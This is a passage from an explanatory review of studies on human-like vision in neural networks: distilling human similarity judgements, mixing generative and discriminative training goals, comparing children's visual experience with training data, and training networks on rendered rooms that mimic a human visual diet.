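For three pictures, the softmax function turns the three similarities into the probability that each pair is the most alike. Suppose a mug and a bowl have a similarity of 2.0, the mug and a cat 0.5, and the bowl and the cat 0.3. The probabilities are 71%, 16% and 13%, so the cat has a 71% chance of being the odd one out. Training adjusted W and b to bring these probabilities close to those estimated from people's answers. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreements among people limit agreement to 66.7%.

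The team then sorted ImageNet's training pictures into clusters of similar images and drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave its probabilities, p, for every set. Finally, the team retrained other models (the "students") to bring their own probabilities, q, close to the teacher's by minimising

Σ p ln(p / q)

with a penalty for moving too far from their original parameters.

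Retraining made the students' judgements much more like people's. The team collected new judgements from 473 people, including some on sets of three pictures from unrelated categories. On those sets, the students agreed with the majority 35 to 57% of the time before retraining and 66 to 69% after it. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time.

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured robustness by training a new last layer on the original and retrained versions of each model, then comparing their accuracy on several versions of ImageNet.

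| Test images | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with corrected labels | +1.5 points |
| Unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong (ImageNet-A) | +5.6 points |
| Blur, noise and similar damage (ImageNet-C) | +1.8 points |
| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | +1.4 points |

The largest gain for any one model on ImageNet-A was 9.5 points. The gains on damaged pictures and renditions were about the same as the gain on ordinary photographs, so they are weak evidence of greater robustness. The SigLIP models became slightly worse on both damaged pictures and renditions. All the models in the main comparison improved on BREEDS, which tests whether a model can recognise new kinds of things within the classes it has learned. For example, a model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles.

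Because these results come from an experiment, they show that the whole procedure causes the gains. They don't show how much the human judgements contribute, because the students also learn from a strong teacher. To separate the two, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had no human data. In tests of learning a class from a single picture, most of the gain remained. Using the human data improved results for 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, but usually by a small amount. They report this control for single-picture learning and for agreement with people, but not for the shifted test sets. The teacher's own encoder improved on BREEDS after the same retraining, which is some indirect evidence that the human judgements also help with shifts. Copying its own original similarities is unlikely to explain that improvement, although the way the team grouped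 the pictures may also have helped.

The benefit also shrinks for stronger models. For SigLIP 2, one of the best encoders on ObjectNet, retraining had a negligible or even harmful effect on performance on the shifted versions of ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues give no ObjectNet scores for their retrained models. Learning that mugs belong with bowls rather than cats may help a model group unfamiliar objects, but it is unclear why this would help the model recognise an upside-down mug.

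### Between classifying and generating

Classifiers built from image generators may also have human-like vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites a 2024 study in which such classifiers came close to human accuracy on shifted images and made errors similar to people's. But image generators usually differ from ordinary classifiers in size, design and training data as well as task.

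Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied only the training goal. Discriminative training teaches a network which label fits an image. Generative training teaches it which images are likely to occur at all. For an image x and a label y, the two goals correspond to the two terms in

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

One network can learn both goals, because its raw scores for the labels can also show how typical an image is. The researchers scaled the generative and discriminative goals to have similar effects on training, then weighted them by α and 1 − α respectively. They trained networks at 11 settings, from α = 0 (an ordinary classifier) to α = 1 (purely generative), and tested them on the 17 sets of altered images that Geirhos's group used in 2021.

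Error consistency, which measures whether people and a model fail on the same images, peaked at an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Chang Ortega and colleagues also plot accuracy on the altered images, but they say only that mixed models "retain strong generalization", not where accuracy peaked. The study therefore doesn't show that the most human-like setting is also the most accurate.

This result is reasonable evidence that the training goal affects likeness to people, since the design and data stayed the same. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each setting had only two training runs. A peak below α = 1 is unsurprising, because a purely generative network doesn't learn to assign labels. The comparison with α = 0 is more informative, but error consistency depends partly on accuracy, so a change in accuracy could explain some of the difference.

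The setting that made the network most human-like also depended on how the researchers measured likeness. It was about 0.3 when they measured how closely the network matched people in which parts of a picture it used, and about 0.8 when they measured how closely it matched them in which pictures it was unsure about. The images with altered colours, noise, outlines or textures also provide little evidence of how these networks would handle new viewpoints or clutter.

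### How much children need to see

Huber and colleagues found that young children already cope well with noisy and warped pictures. They also estimated how many views children had had by multiplying their waking time by the number of times per second that their eyes come to rest, which gives about 779 million views by the age of 13 to 15. SWAG, the network trained on Instagram pictures, processed about 7.2 billion images, counting repeats. The 13- to 15-year-olds and SWAG both named roughly 65% of the more heavily distorted pictures correctly, but SWAG needed about nine times as many images.

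BiT-M, a network trained on 14 million different images, was about as robust as a child of six or seven. Whether the child has seen more than the network depends on what counts as a new view. A child that age has been awake for roughly 110 million seconds, so counting one new view every eight seconds would also give about 14 million.

Children also seem to recognise objects in much the same way as adults. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, 88% of the answers from children aged four to six that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape. Networks relied more on texture. Robustness and human-like use of shape therefore occur together in young children, but this is only a correlation. Unlike networks, children also have evolved brains, move their eyes and see solid objects. The results show that robustness to distortions doesn't require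 billions of images, but they don't show which feature of human vision makes this possible.

### Training on a human visual diet

Children see different kinds of images from those used to train classifiers, and researchers can copy what children see. In *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet*, Madan, Li and colleagues (2022) imitated two features of those images: the same few places appear in different light and from different angles, and objects nearly always appear in their surroundings.

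The team built computer models of 1,288 real rooms and rendered them under changing conditions. They divided the possible lighting conditions into five groups and kept one for testing, then did the same for surface materials and for viewpoint. The viewpoint groups differed in how high or low the camera pointed. They trained networks on either one or all of the other four groups, always with the same total number of images.

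| Condition that was new in the test | ResNet-18, one training group | ResNet-18, four training groups | HDNet, four training groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85% | 94% | 98% |
| Materials | 64% | 89% | 94% |
| Viewpoint | 63% | 73% | 83% |

ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, received only the object, cropped from its surroundings. Its accuracy improved when the training images were more varied, even though their number stayed the same, which is good evidence that variety causes better generalisation. Even with four training groups, its accuracy was lowest on new viewpoints. This fits the earlier experiments, where training on more views of rendered objects helped with only some new views.

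HDNet, Madan and colleagues' own network, processes both the cropped object and the whole scene. Its training also brings together the features of objects from the same category under different conditions. When the team heavily blurred the surroundings in both training and testing, HDNet's accuracy fell by 4 points for new lighting, 11 for new materials and 7 for new viewpoints, so it was using the scene.

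The test of adding the scene to a ResNet is less convincing. The paper reports gains of 9 to 19 points and says both versions were trained on four groups, but the scores for the version without the scene are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for training on one group. If the four-group scores in the table are used instead, adding the scene gains 1 point for lighting and loses 6 for materials and 1 for viewpoint.

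Rotating, resizing and changing the contrast of existing pictures helped less than rendering new ones under more conditions, and repainting pictures with an image-processing program helped less than using new materials. One kind of variety was also a poor substitute for another. For example, when models were tested on new viewpoints, training with varied lighting usually gave accuracy at least 10% lower than training with varied viewpoints.

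In a final test, the networks trained only on renderings and then classified 350 real photographs. HDNet scored 69%, compared with 51% for the best network trained without the human-like diet. The two networks also differed in design, so the diet alone may not explain the gap. The team took the photographs from the same collection of rooms it had used for its renderings, and left out blurred and very cluttered photographs.

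These experiments show that some features of human experience can make a network more robust, but not that they do so by making it more human-like, because Madan and colleagues didn't compare its errors with people's. Each kind of variety in the training data helped most with the same kind of change, so much of the benefit may come from familiarity with those conditions. The rendered rooms also kept their original layouts, so the surroundings remained a reliable clue to each object. HDNet uses the surroundings, which could lead it to misidentify an object in an unusual place, such as a mug in a flower bed.
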